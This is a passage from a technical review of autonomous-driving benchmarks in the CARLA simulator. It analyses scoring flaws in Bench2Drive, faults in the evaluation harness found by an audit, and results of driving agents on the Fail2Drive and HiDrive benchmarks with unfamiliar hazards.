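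Some violations carry no penalty. An agent could speed on all 220 Bench2Drive routes and still score 100 on both overall measures. Leaving the scene of a crash is not penalized either, and it can raise the score. An agent that hits a car 40 percent of the way along a route and stays there scores 24 points, while one that drives on and finishes scores 60. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw PlanT 2.0 accelerate after many of its crashes, often into further collisions. Its training data contain no crashes, so it was carrying on as usual and had not learned to exploit the score. But the scoring gives developers little reason to correct this behavior.

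### Infraction rates on long routes

TransFuser++ has a driving score of 84.2 on Bench2Drive. On the Town13 routes, Koran and colleagues measured a score of 4.4 and about 1.6 collisions per kilometre. Nguyen and colleagues report roughly 100 scenarios on a Town13 route, or about eight per kilometre. If the scenarios are evenly spread, TransFuser++ has about one collision for every five it meets. On Bench2Drive, where nearly every route has one main hazard, it fails 33 percent of routes. Much of the drop in score therefore comes from combining dozens of hazards into each route's score, rather than from worse handling of each hazard. The comparison is rough because the Bench2Drive figure includes failures of all kinds, not only collisions, and because the agent had not trained in Town13.

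Infraction rates by type show more than the driving score does. Koran and colleagues found that collisions far outnumbered red-light and stop-sign violations. Between the training town and Town13, vehicle collisions rose from 1.21 to 1.63 per kilometre, but pedestrian collisions rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.03 to 0.20. These figures come from a separate breakdown and add up to slightly more than the overall rate. Many timeouts and blocked routes followed a collision, so counting every infraction as a separate failing would exaggerate how many different things the agent does wrong.

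TFv6 is much stronger, with driving scores of 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, but it scores only 3.5 on Town13. Nguyen and colleagues report a penalty factor of 0.22 per kilometre for TFv6 on Town13, compared with 0.04 for TransFuser++ and 0.63 for PDM-Lite. They appear to use the harsher factors from the normalised driving score, in which a vehicle collision has a factor of 0.12. On that assumption, the penalties are equivalent to about 0.7 vehicle collisions per kilometre for TFv6, 1.5 for TransFuser++ and 0.2 for PDM-Lite. The TransFuser++ estimate is close to the rate Koran and colleagues counted directly, which supports the conversion. At 0.7 per kilometre, TFv6 would have the equivalent of nearly nine vehicle collisions on a full 12.4-kilometre route, despite scoring 95 on Bench2Drive.

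A change that improves the average can also make one kind of failure more common. When Nguyen and colleagues changed how their agent uses navigation points, infractions fell overall, but the agent strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered sharply back towards the next point after drifting off course. Similarly, the version of PlanT 2.0 with the best score on the Town13 routes hit static objects more often than a version that sets its speed differently. Their scores were 28.6 and 21.3, and their rates of hitting static objects were 0.14 and 0.10.

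### Failing one scenario always or every scenario sometimes

Suppose one agent fails a single scenario type every time and passes everything else, while another fails every route with a probability of 10 percent. The agent with the single weakness has a success rate of 97.7 percent, and the uniformly unreliable agent averages 90. A table of results by scenario type tells them apart after one run:

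| Failures in five routes of one type | Types, agent with one weakness | Types, uniformly unreliable agent (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0004 |

If failures are independent, the uniformly unreliable agent would fail all five routes of at least one type in only about one run in 2,300. An agent that fails all five routes of a type therefore almost certainly has a specific weakness.

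The five ability scores are too coarse to show whether an agent repeatedly fails the same scenario. An agent that hits the pedestrian on all five routes of one emergency-braking scenario, but passes every other route in that group, passes 55 of 60 routes and scores 91.7 percent. VECTOR-Drive has the same score, the highest for emergency braking in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. It may have failed all five routes of one scenario, or one route in each of five scenarios.

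A worst-group score is the lowest success rate among all the groups. If the groups are scenario types, the agent with one weakness scores zero, which exposes the weakness. But with only five routes per type, an agent with no particular weakness can also score low. The uniformly unreliable agent has a true success rate of 90 percent in every type, yet its worst type would score 60 percent or lower in 98 percent of runs, because at least one type nearly always does badly by chance. Larger groups reduce this effect but make a single bad scenario harder to see.

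The evaluator can solve most of the problem by taking the worst type from the first run and repeating its five routes with new random seeds. The uniformly unreliable agent will pass about nine in ten of them, while the agent with a real weakness will fail again. For example, BLUE scored exactly 50 in giving way in all three runs by Ling and colleagues. If it had a one-half probability of passing each of the ten routes, it would score exactly 50 all three times only 1.5 percent of the time. It is much more likely that BLUE passes the same routes each time and fails the others.

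Repeated runs can also reveal a consistent failure within a scenario type. An agent that fails only in fog might pass four of the five routes in every run, and its failures can look random unless someone checks whether the same route fails each time. Many published results don't allow this check. Fang and colleagues' 220-route scores come from one run of one trained model. *AgentMoT* reports a driving score of 95.1 for its full system on 60 routes covering all 44 types, so at least 28 types appear only once.

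### One summary number or a threshold for each rule

A single score is useful because it draws on every route, so chance affects it less than a success rate based on five routes. It also lets researchers compare many agents and stops them from choosing whichever of 44 results looks best. Partial credit helps rank weak agents that would fail nearly every route under pass/fail scoring.

An average driving score lets good results in one area cancel out bad results in another, which is its main weakness for safety. Separate thresholds for each area prevent this. For example, a benchmark could require an agent to obey at least 95 percent of the stop signs it reaches. An agent that runs all 15 stop signs would then fail with 0 percent, despite its driving score of 98.6. The thresholds must also include a minimum for progress, because a car that never moves would meet all the others.

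Someone has to choose the thresholds, and an agent just below one may drive no worse than an agent just above it. Five routes per scenario type can expose an agent that always fails, but they can't show that an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time. Requiring no infractions would be too strict for current agents, since even PDM-Lite, which has full knowledge of the simulator, fails about 9 percent of Bench2Drive routes.

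The driving score is a reasonable first measure for comparing two versions of an agent during development, if a table of results by scenario type accompanies it. It isn't enough to support a claim that an agent is safe, because an agent with a high average can still repeatedly hit pedestrians in one type of situation. That claim needs separate limits on infraction rates, at least for collisions with people and for running red lights. The harness already records every infraction on every route, so researchers could publish these rates without running extra simulations.

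## How the test software itself distorts scores

The evaluation harness gives the agent its route and turns the agent's planned path into steering, so a fault in the harness can change the score of an unchanged agent. In an October 2026 audit of Bench2Drive, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found faults in the steering controller, the navigation signal and the comfort score.

### When the controller steers instead of the agent

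Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one angle towards a point about 4 metres ahead on the agent's planned path and another towards the next point on the route that the harness supplies. If the route-point angle is smaller, or if the tracking error is large, the controller discards the agent's angle and steers towards the route point. This rule is meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it overrode the agent's steering in more than half of all frames.

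The override can cancel a swerve. Suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane, and the agent plans a path that moves 1 metre to the left over the next 4 metres, an angle of 14 degrees. The next route point is straight ahead, beyond the car, at 0 degrees. The controller uses the smaller angle, so it drives straight at the car. If this happens at every obstacle, the agent appears to have a consistent weakness that the controller actually causes.

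The override can also hide drift. Suppose the car is half a metre right of the lane's centre, and the agent plans to move another 10 centimetres right over the next 4 metres, an angle of 1.4 degrees. A route point in the middle of the lane 65 metres ahead is only 0.4 degrees to the left, so the controller steers left and the car returns to the centre. In the earlier model of compounding errors, this makes $k$ negative regardless of how the agent itself responds to being off-centre. The test no longer measures whether the agent can correct its own mistakes, which is a main reason for testing in closed loop.

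Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the override off and retested UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes that Jia and colleagues selected for quick tests during development. They also tested a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next route point. The table gives driving scores, with the number of successful routes in brackets.

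| Program | Default harness | Override off | Override off, route points repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 (3) | 19.76 (0) | 26.06 (1) |
| VAD | 52.37 (3) | 52.49 (3) | 59.32 (3) |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 (2) | not tested | not tested |

UniAD and VAD look equally good under the default harness, but only UniAD depended heavily on the controller's steering. Chance probably doesn't explain UniAD's 34-point drop. Scores on Bench2Drive typically vary by 1 to 2 points between runs, according to the *FAQ* for the LEAD driving software, which would be roughly 5 to 9 points on a set with 22 times fewer routes. The gains of 6 and 7 points from repairing the route points fall within that range, so they are much less certain.

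### The sensor-free baseline

The constant-speed program cannot brake for a pedestrian or a red light, yet its driving score came within five points of both agents' scores, so following the route alone can score around 50 on Dev10. Its two successful routes contribute 20 points to its driving score, so its eight failed routes average 36 points. The same calculation gives 33 for UniAD's failed routes and 32 for VAD's. Each agent's lead under the default harness therefore comes from one additional successful route.

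Bench2Drive already had a sensor-free baseline, AD-MLP, which extrapolates the car's recent motion. Zhai and colleagues introduced AD-MLP in 2023 to expose the weakness of the open-loop nuScenes test. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a note in the code repository for the TransFuser++ agent, reports that AD-MLP was still the best method on that test after many later papers.

*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists AD-MLP with a driving score of 18.05 and no successful routes on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. *Common Mistakes* treats a poor AD-MLP score as a sign of a good benchmark, and Bench2Drive passes that check. But AD-MLP only tests whether an agent can succeed by continuing its recent motion. The constant-speed program tests whether following the route points is enough, and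 on Dev10 it often is. The two scores come from different sets of routes, so the size of the gap between them means little. Even so, a sensor-free baseline should use every non-sensor signal the harness supplies, because any of them could account for an agent's score.

### Route points that are too far ahead

The harness adds points between CARLA's widely spaced route points so that there is one about every metre, each with its own command. At every step, it selects one point and passes its position and command to the agent. Some agents, including UniAD and VAD, use the command, while others, such as SimLingo and TFv6, use the position.

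In the training data, the selected point stays just ahead of the car. Its median distance is 4.94 metres, and it is between 4.06 and 6.60 metres away in 90 percent of frames. During the test, the harness selects from a thinned-out version of the line, so the point is much further away and jumps ahead by tens of metres. The median distance was 64.6 metres in UniAD's test drives, nearly half the length of a typical Bench2Drive route, and 16.6 metres in VAD's. For UniAD, the point was behind the car in 13.7 percent of frames.

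At 30 km/h, a command attached to a point 65 metres ahead arrives about seven seconds earlier than one attached to a point 5 metres ahead. The agent may start a right turn before it reaches the junction, then receive the command to go straight while already facing right. The training data contain no such combination, and an agent that steers between the two directions could drive somewhere dangerous.

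Aghajanzadeh and colleagues repaired the selection as follows:

1. The harness keeps the full line, with a point about every metre.
2. It moves forward along the line past any point that is behind the car or less than 4.06 metres away.
3. It passes on the first remaining point, with its command, and never moves back along the line.

The 4.06 metres came from the training data before the test was run, so it was not tuned to raise the scores. After the repair, the median distance to the point fell to 6.3 metres for UniAD and 6.1 for VAD. The repair also removed most of UniAD's extreme cases. The distance exceeded in 5 percent of its frames fell from 130 metres to 20. For VAD, that distance fell only from 49 metres to 46, and the share of frames with the point behind the car rose from 0.6 to 12.7 percent. In those frames, VAD had left its path and the route ran back behind it.

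They tested this repair only with the override off, so its effect under the default controller is unknown. The two faults probably reinforce each other. If the car is half a metre off-centre on a straight road, a route point 65 metres ahead is 0.4 degrees to the side, but one 5 metres ahead is nearly 6 degrees. A distant point therefore more often gives the smaller angle, which triggers the override.

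Together, the two repairs have a smaller effect on the full 220-route benchmark than on the ten routes of Dev10. On the full benchmark, UniAD loses about a fifth of its published score and VAD gains about 4 points, which puts VAD ahead. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suggest that UniAD's standing on Bench2Drive is "largely an artifact of the harness", but this description fits the Dev10 results better than the full results.

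### Route-following as a learned shortcut

An agent can also learn to depend on route points without any override. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one version of TransFuser with route points and another with commands only. They tested both in towns left out of the training data and averaged the results over three training runs with three tests each. The version with route points completed 84 percent of the distance and never strayed from its route, while the version with commands only completed 56 percent and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

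The route points in CARLA lie in the centre of the lane, and the expert always drives through them, so an agent can learn to steer towards the nearest one. When Jaeger and colleagues forced agents out of their lane, the agents planned paths towards the next point. Reaching it returned them to the centre of the lane and erased their accumulated steering error. The points gave agents precise information about the lane at regular intervals, which explains how agents without recovery training could finish routes of about 1.5 kilometres.

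The shortcut fails when the next route point is far away and around a bend, because steering straight at it cuts the corner. TransFuser and another agent, TCP, both drove into the oncoming lane this way at night. TransFuser's internal map of the road was quite accurate in that scene, but its planned path followed the route point instead. An agent that relies on this shortcut can follow most routes well and still make the same dangerous mistake at such bends.

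Two changes to TransFuser reduced its collisions with static objects. The original agent averaged its visual features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded information about where things were. Keeping this information cut the collision rate from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training views from a shifted and rotated camera, which show the agent how to return to its lane, cut the rate to 0.10.

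These results may help explain why UniAD needed the override. UniAD receives only commands, so the controller was adding the lane information that made such a difference to TransFuser. But VAD also receives only commands, and it drove just as well without the override. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues observe that UniAD perceives its surroundings well but makes little use of that information when planning. They replaced UniAD's planning component with a new one and raised its score on the 220 routes from 45.8 to 74.3. This supports their explanation, but the new planner also receives the position of the route point, so better planning may not account for the whole gain.

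### A comfort score that rewards standing still

Bench2Drive took its comfort limits from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded human driving. The comfort software, however, processes CARLA's data differently from nuPlan:

- **Sampling rate:** The software assumes 10 measurements per second, but CARLA records 20. This makes the calculated jerk wrong by a factor of two.
- **Smoothing:** The software smooths over 7 frames, or 0.35 seconds. nuPlan smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and calculates jerk over 1.5 seconds. The shorter window leaves more noise, which looks like jerky driving.
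- **Units:** CARLA reports turning in degrees, but the limits are in radians. The software reads a gentle turn of 10 degrees per second as 10 radians per second, or about one and a half full rotations every second.
- **Turning acceleration:** The software compares the rate of turning with a limit for how quickly that rate changes.
- **Segment edges:** The software smooths each 20-frame segment separately, which creates false jolts where segments meet.

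Aghajanzadeh and colleagues state that the sampling error inflates jerk. It seems more likely to reduce it, because dividing a change by 0.1 seconds when it took 0.05 would halve the result. Their corrected scores are unaffected because they use the right time step.

Together, these errors cause nearly every segment with movement to fail. Because each segment lasts one second, an agent that gets stuck keeps adding segments that are scored as comfortable. Across eight agents, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. Fixing the errors reduced it only to 0.66, because a stationary car still passes every check.

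The proposed replacement divides each route into 100 stretches of equal length. A stretch counts as comfortable only if every frame in it stays within the limits, and the score pools the stretches from all routes. A car that stops doesn't enter a new stretch, so waiting can't raise its score. The replacement reduced the correlation to 0.06.

| Agent | Time stationary | Original comfort | Errors fixed | Distance-based comfort |
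|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 |
| CaRL | 24.8% | 22.8 | 61.4 | 71.8 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 22.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 |
| TFv6 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 26.0 | 29.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 |

The new score was designed to have a low correlation with stationary time, so that low correlation isn't independent evidence that the score measures comfort. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also checked speed, since faster driving should be less comfortable. The new score falls with speed (a correlation of −0.69) more consistently than the original does (−0.41), but with only eight agents, this is modest evidence that it measures comfort.

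The original comfort score also made good driving look harsh, with a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score. After correction, the eight agents show no such trade-off at equal speed, though a weak one could still exist. The corrected score keeps nuPlan's limits for ordinary driving, so an emergency stop still counts as uncomfortable. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh et al.) omits Bench2Drive's comfort score from its comparisons.

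### Which scores the faults affect

The steering override affects only agents that pass their waypoints to Bench2Drive's default controller. Of the eight agents in the audit, only UniAD and VAD do this, so the high scores of agents such as TFv6 and SimLingo don't depend on it. Whether the route-point mismatch affects an agent depends on how developers collected its training data, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check this for the other six. The comfort errors affect all eight agents, but they don't change driving scores or success rates.

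Although their scores are low, UniAD and VAD matter because papers often use them as baselines for new agents. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues have a stake in these scores, since their own planner replaces parts of both agents. However, they compared their planner with UniAD's higher published score rather than the corrected one, which made their improvement look smaller.

There is no known public reply from Jia and colleagues, but their project log records earlier faults that users reported. In July 2024, they acknowledged that the test software for UniAD and VAD used the wrong position or orientation for the rear camera. They first left the error in place to stay consistent with published results, then fixed it in August. They also left a bug in VAD's data-loading code for the same reason, expecting little effect. Keeping a known fault makes new scores comparable with old ones but leaves the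 same error in all of them. For existing results, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend reporting the score without the override next to the original.

Another fault in the log could have directly caused a repeated failure. For the first two weeks after the full dataset's release in June 2024, one download site had only empty files for a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses as the car turns. An agent trained on that copy would have had no examples of the scenario from the dataset. The version of a baseline also matters. *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4*, from Thinklab-SJTU, the group behind Bench2Drive, is a newer set of trained models based on a later version of the dataset.

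### Checks that expose these faults

*Common Mistakes* lists errors in how researchers use benchmarks, such as training on the test towns, leaving out the dangerous scenarios or setting the wrong traffic density. It recommends rerunning older agents instead of copying their scores from other papers. Rerunning them would catch many of these errors, but not a fault in the harness, because the new run would have the same fault.

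Simple programs with predictable results are better at exposing faults in the test software. A program that follows route points at constant speed should score far below any agent that uses its cameras well. A program that keeps the car parked should not earn a high comfort score, but it would get a perfect one under Bench2Drive's original rules. Both tests take few resources because neither program needs training.

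Researchers can use logs to find where a problem comes from. If the harness records both the steering angle the agent planned and the one the controller applied, researchers can count how often the two differ. They can also check whether an agent that hits every obstacle of one kind had tried to steer around them. Comparing the distances to route points in training and testing would have revealed the mismatch before any agent drove.

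Published tables can also contain warning signs. Hua and colleagues list AD-MLP with a success rate of 0 percent across all 220 routes but 4.4 percent on the traffic-sign routes, which are among those 220. The two figures can't both be right if they use the same runs and definition of success.

Researchers can also remove or scramble one input to see whether the score depends on it. Hua and colleagues did this with TransFuser's navigation commands on NAVSIM, the benchmark based on real recordings. The agent scored 84.0 out of 100 with correct commands, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with random ones, so the average score barely measures whether the agent follows directions. A wrong command can still be dangerous in a particular scene. At a roundabout where the recorded driver went left, the command "turn right" made TransFuser plan a path against the traffic.

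## Tests with hazards the agent has not seen in training

A high score on Bench2Drive may partly reflect memorisation, because agents train on the same scenario types that the benchmark tests. CARLA also has few 3D models for each kind of obstacle, so an agent can pass by recognising the scenario and repeating what the expert did. Two benchmarks from 2026, Fail2Drive and HiDrive, add hazards that the standard training data don't contain.

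Some agents have also been trained in the town where they are tested. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained one version of PlanT 2.0 with data from Town13, which contains CARLA's validation routes, and another without it. Without Town13, the normalised driving score on those routes was 13.4 instead of 28.6. TransFuser++'s score fell by a similar proportion, from 4.94 to 2.12. Testing in an unseen town may not explain PlanT 2.0's whole drop, because Town13 had supplied almost 40 percent of its data, and repeating the remaining data to fill the gap made the second version's training data less varied.

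### Pairs of routes that differ in one change

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, consists of 100 pairs of short routes in Town13. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic. One uses standard CARLA content, and the other adds or replaces one thing. For example, a zebra replaces a pedestrian who crosses the road. If an agent brakes for the pedestrian but not for the zebra, the location and the traffic can't be the reason.

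The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes in four groups.

| Group | Classes | Example of a change | Correct response | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | A construction site stands beside the road | Drive on as usual | 4.4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | 5 | An animal crosses in place of a pedestrian | Slow down or stop | 7.2% |
| Visual, lateral | 3 | An unfamiliar object blocks the lane | Steer around it | 33.6% |
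| Behaviour | 4 | Hay bales close the whole road | Stop and wait | 53.6% |

The last column shows how much the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) fell between the familiar and the changed routes. Each value is an average over the four agents that did well on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The harmonic mean, $2\,DS\cdot SR/(DS+SR)$, is low if either measure is low.

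The drops in the table measure different things. In the visual groups, the familiar route usually has a hazard of its own in the same place, so the drop mostly reflects unfamiliarity. But for the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route has no hazard, so an agent that handled every hazard badly, familiar or not, would also show a large drop. The 53.6 percent therefore combines the effect of the hazard being unfamiliar with the effect of there being a hazard at all.

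Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenario definitions or new 3D models. They allow pretraining on general collections of images and text, because nobody could trace everything in a large model's training data.

### How far success rates fell

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned agents, each with three random seeds, and a rule-based privileged expert.

| Agent | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
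|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The headline result, an average drop of 22.8 percent for the learned agents, is relative to each agent's success on familiar routes. Average success fell by 15 percentage points, from 63 to 48 percent. The relative measure becomes unreliable for weak agents, because they succeed so rarely that a small change produces a large percentage. For example, UniAD's harmonic mean in the lateral group was 84 percent higher on the changed routes, but it rose only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

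The expert's small drop doesn't show that it copes well with surprises, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

SimLingo and TransFuser++ performed almost equally on familiar routes, but with unfamiliar hazards SimLingo dropped 24 percentage points and TransFuser++ dropped 17. SimLingo builds on a vision-language model pretrained on large collections of images and text, but this pretraining evidently didn't prevent the drop.

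Driving scores on Fail2Drive also need careful reading, because they most likely include a penalty for slow driving, which Bench2Drive results usually leave out. The expert's driving score on familiar routes is 95.6, lower than its success rate of 97.0, which can happen only if the score includes a penalty that doesn't fail a route.

### Blocked roads, printed walls and missing cones

On some routes, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the agent has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5 percent on these routes, the largest drop among the four stronger agents, even though it receives exact object positions. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7 percent, but in one failure it correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed. CARLA's standard scenarios always leave a way past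 the obstacle, so the agents had never seen the expert wait for a blocked road to clear.

All four agents failed when a wall blocked the road, and their harmonic means fell from around 100 to zero. In four of the five cases, the wall had a full-size photograph of a road on it. SimLingo steered along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. But the photograph can't explain every failure, because PlanT 2.0 has no camera and TransFuser++ also has LiDAR, whose distance readings don't depend on the photograph.

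On other routes, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car. The agent should follow at a safe distance or overtake safely. Agents often drove too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo collided in 87 percent of cases, and its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It planned to slow down, but its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The agents had learned to follow vehicles, but this didn't carry over to pedestrians.

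The construction-site tests show most clearly what the agents react to. A standard CARLA site has a large warning sign followed by traffic cones. When the cones were removed but the sign stayed in the lane, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to zero. Without the sign, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33.2 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that TransFuser++ depends on how the complete site appears in its LiDAR data.

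Entirely new obstacles caused failures in all four agents. TransFuser++ had the highest harmonic mean on these routes, 22.8, while the other three scored between 11 and 12. In one example, the obstacle is clearly visible in TransFuser++'s LiDAR data, but the agent predicts no bounding box for it and drives into it. Many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's original ones, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

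### Where agents held up

Agents mostly ignored things that shouldn't affect their driving, such as a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child at a bus stop. The main exception was PlanT 2.0, which swerved for a construction site in the next lane and for a mailbox on the centre line, where CARLA would put a traffic cone. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10 percent slower on these routes than on the matching familiar ones.

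Changes to stop signs, such as snow or stickers, made no difference to three of the four agents. The fourth, SimLingo, had its stop-sign violations rise from 6 to 33 percent of cases. It still recognised the signs, but it stopped too far from the line for CARLA to count the stop. Stopping too far back is much less serious than driving through the junction, but CARLA records both as the same violation.

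HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to brake for deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat like a person's, than for pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when the vehicle that took their right of way at a junction was an ordinary car instead of the emergency vehicle used in CARLA's standard scenarios.

### Newer agents on Fail2Drive

Agents from late 2025 and 2026 succeed more often on Fail2Drive than earlier agents, but their success rates fall by about the same proportion when the hazard changes. The success rates below come from the comparison in *AutoAgent0*.

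| Agent | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | 17% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | 29% |

These five lose 22 percent on average, only slightly less than the original seven. The gap looks larger when measured by failures. BridgeDrive fails 5 percent of the familiar routes and 25 percent of the changed ones, so unfamiliar hazards make it fail five times as often.

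Larger gains on the changed routes have come from software that supervises an agent. *AutoAgent0* checks each planned path against a separate picture of the scene and looks for another manoeuvre if the path seems unsafe. It raised success on the changed routes from 75.0 to 85.3 percent for BridgeDrive and from 52.7 to 81.0 percent for SparseDriveV2. Its developers used some of the routes for calibration, but SparseDriveV2 improved just as much on the 80 pairs they held out. Response time is a bigger concern, because the simulator pauses while the software makes a recovery decision. This typically takes about four seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres.

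*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined existing agents with hand-built driving skills, such as planning a path around an obstruction. The system raised BridgeDrive's average success rate across familiar and changed Fail2Drive routes from 85.0 to 96.5 percent, close to the expert's 96.2 percent. But coding agents had revised the skills after studying runs on Fail2Drive, so the hazards were no longer new to the system as a whole, even though the driving agents' weights stayed fixed.

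An earlier version of ROSE-Drive gives better evidence, because Huang and colleagues froze it before making any revisions for Fail2Drive. It raised SimLingo's average success from 67.2 to 80.0 percent, and the revised version raised it to 92.0 percent. About half of the total gain came before anyone had adapted the system to this benchmark. The system also gave SimLingo a LiDAR-based detector, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the driving skills.

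### HiDrive's scenarios and penalties

Xia and colleagues released HiDrive in May 2026. It has 330 routes and 94 scenarios, which they group into 30 abilities and three sets:

- **Basic** covers 11 abilities such as merging, overtaking and getting around obstacles, with a wider range of objects than Bench2Drive.
- **Hard** covers 10 abilities that require knowledge of rules or consideration for others, such as pulling over for the police or slowing down near a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians.
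- **Thorny** covers 9 abilities in which rules conflict or something has gone wrong. In one, an ambulance comes up behind the agent at a red light, and the agent may have to cross the stop line to let it through.

The score for each route is the product of route completion, a legal score and an ethics score:

$$DS_i = RC_i \cdot LS_i \cdot ES_i$$

Both added scores start at 1, and each violation multiplies one of them by a factor. The legal score keeps the standard CARLA penalties for collisions and red lights, but reduces the collision penalties if the agent was braking.

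| Event | Factor | Score affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50, or 0.60 if braking | Legal |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60, or 0.72 if braking | Legal |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65, or 0.78 if braking | Legal |
| Failing to stop for the police | 0 | Legal |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.50 | Ethics |
| Staying behind a very slow vehicle | 0.70 | Ethics |
| Driving too fast past pedestrians at a puddle | 0.80 | Ethics |

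Xia and colleagues want to reward agents that reduce the harm of a collision they can't avoid, but their rule checks only whether the agent applied at least 20 percent of the brake in the frame of the collision or the two frames before it. If a frame lasts 0.05 seconds, as in other CARLA tests, full braking from the earliest of those frames slows the car by only about 3 km/h. An agent that hits a pedestrian at 47 km/h after braking only at the last moment gets the same credit as one that has slowed to 5 km/h. An agent that brakes hard but releases the pedal just before impact gets none. Impact speed, which NeuroNCAP uses, would be a better measure.

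The ethics penalties are also debatable. Failing to yield to an ambulance carries a larger penalty than hitting a pedestrian while braking, and staying behind a slow vehicle carries a larger penalty than splashing someone. Traffic laws also differ on whether a driver may cross a red light to make way for an ambulance. Because the ethics score is separate, readers who disagree with these choices can look at the other scores.

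### Why the Hard set yields higher scores

KnowVal has the highest score of any agent on HiDrive, 46.6. It looks up relevant knowledge, such as traffic rules, and uses a learned model of values to choose between possible paths. Three of HiDrive's five authors also developed KnowVal, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The table shows driving scores for six of the ten agents that Xia and colleagues tested.

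| Agent | Overall | Basic | Hard | Thorny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowVal | 46.6 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 47.9 |
| SimLingo | 42.3 | 39.1 | 50.4 | 43.8 |
| Orion | 37.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | 34.2 | 30.8 | 41.3 | 38.1 |
| DriveAdapter | 29.5 | 27.6 | 34.0 | 30.8 |
| UniAD | 21.9 | 21.2 | 23.6 | 22.3 |

Nine of the ten agents score higher on the Hard set than on the Basic set. Xia and colleagues explain that mistakes on Basic routes often stop the car, whereas the car can keep driving after many mistakes on Hard routes. An agent that speeds through a puddle next to pedestrians and finishes the route without another violation scores 80, so it could fail every puddle test and still get a high score on those routes. An agent that hits a parked car halfway along a Basic route and gets stuck scores 30 (50 × 0.60).

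KnowVal's results fit this explanation. It completes more of the distance on the Hard set than on the Basic set (79.9 versus 70.5 percent) and has a better legal score, but a lower ethics score. The explanation works less well for weaker agents. DriveAdapter covers less distance on the Hard set (34.7 versus 41.8 percent) and still scores higher.

Some of the published figures also contradict the formula. On the Hard set, ThinkTwice has a driving score of 33.5 but a route completion of 31.8. A route's score can't be higher than its completion, so one of these averages is wrong or they cover different routes. DriveTransformer's figures have the same problem.

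The ethics score has the same weakness as collisions per route, because an agent that gets stuck before it reaches the puddle can't lose points there. TCP completes only 24 percent of the distance on HiDrive but has an ethics score of 89.3.

CARLA's ordinary driving score can favour progress over caution in a similar way. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed two parked cars on either side of a road and moved them closer together until they closed the road. They defined the four narrowest gaps as blocked, so the agent should stop. At these gaps, SimLingo hit the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2 points, while TransFuser++, TFv6 and the expert stopped every time and averaged between 38 and 41. Hitting the cars doesn't always lead to a higher score, since BridgeDrive also did so every time and averaged only 36.1. But a developer who selected agents by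 driving score could easily end up with one that forces its way past obstacles.

### Familiar objects or free space

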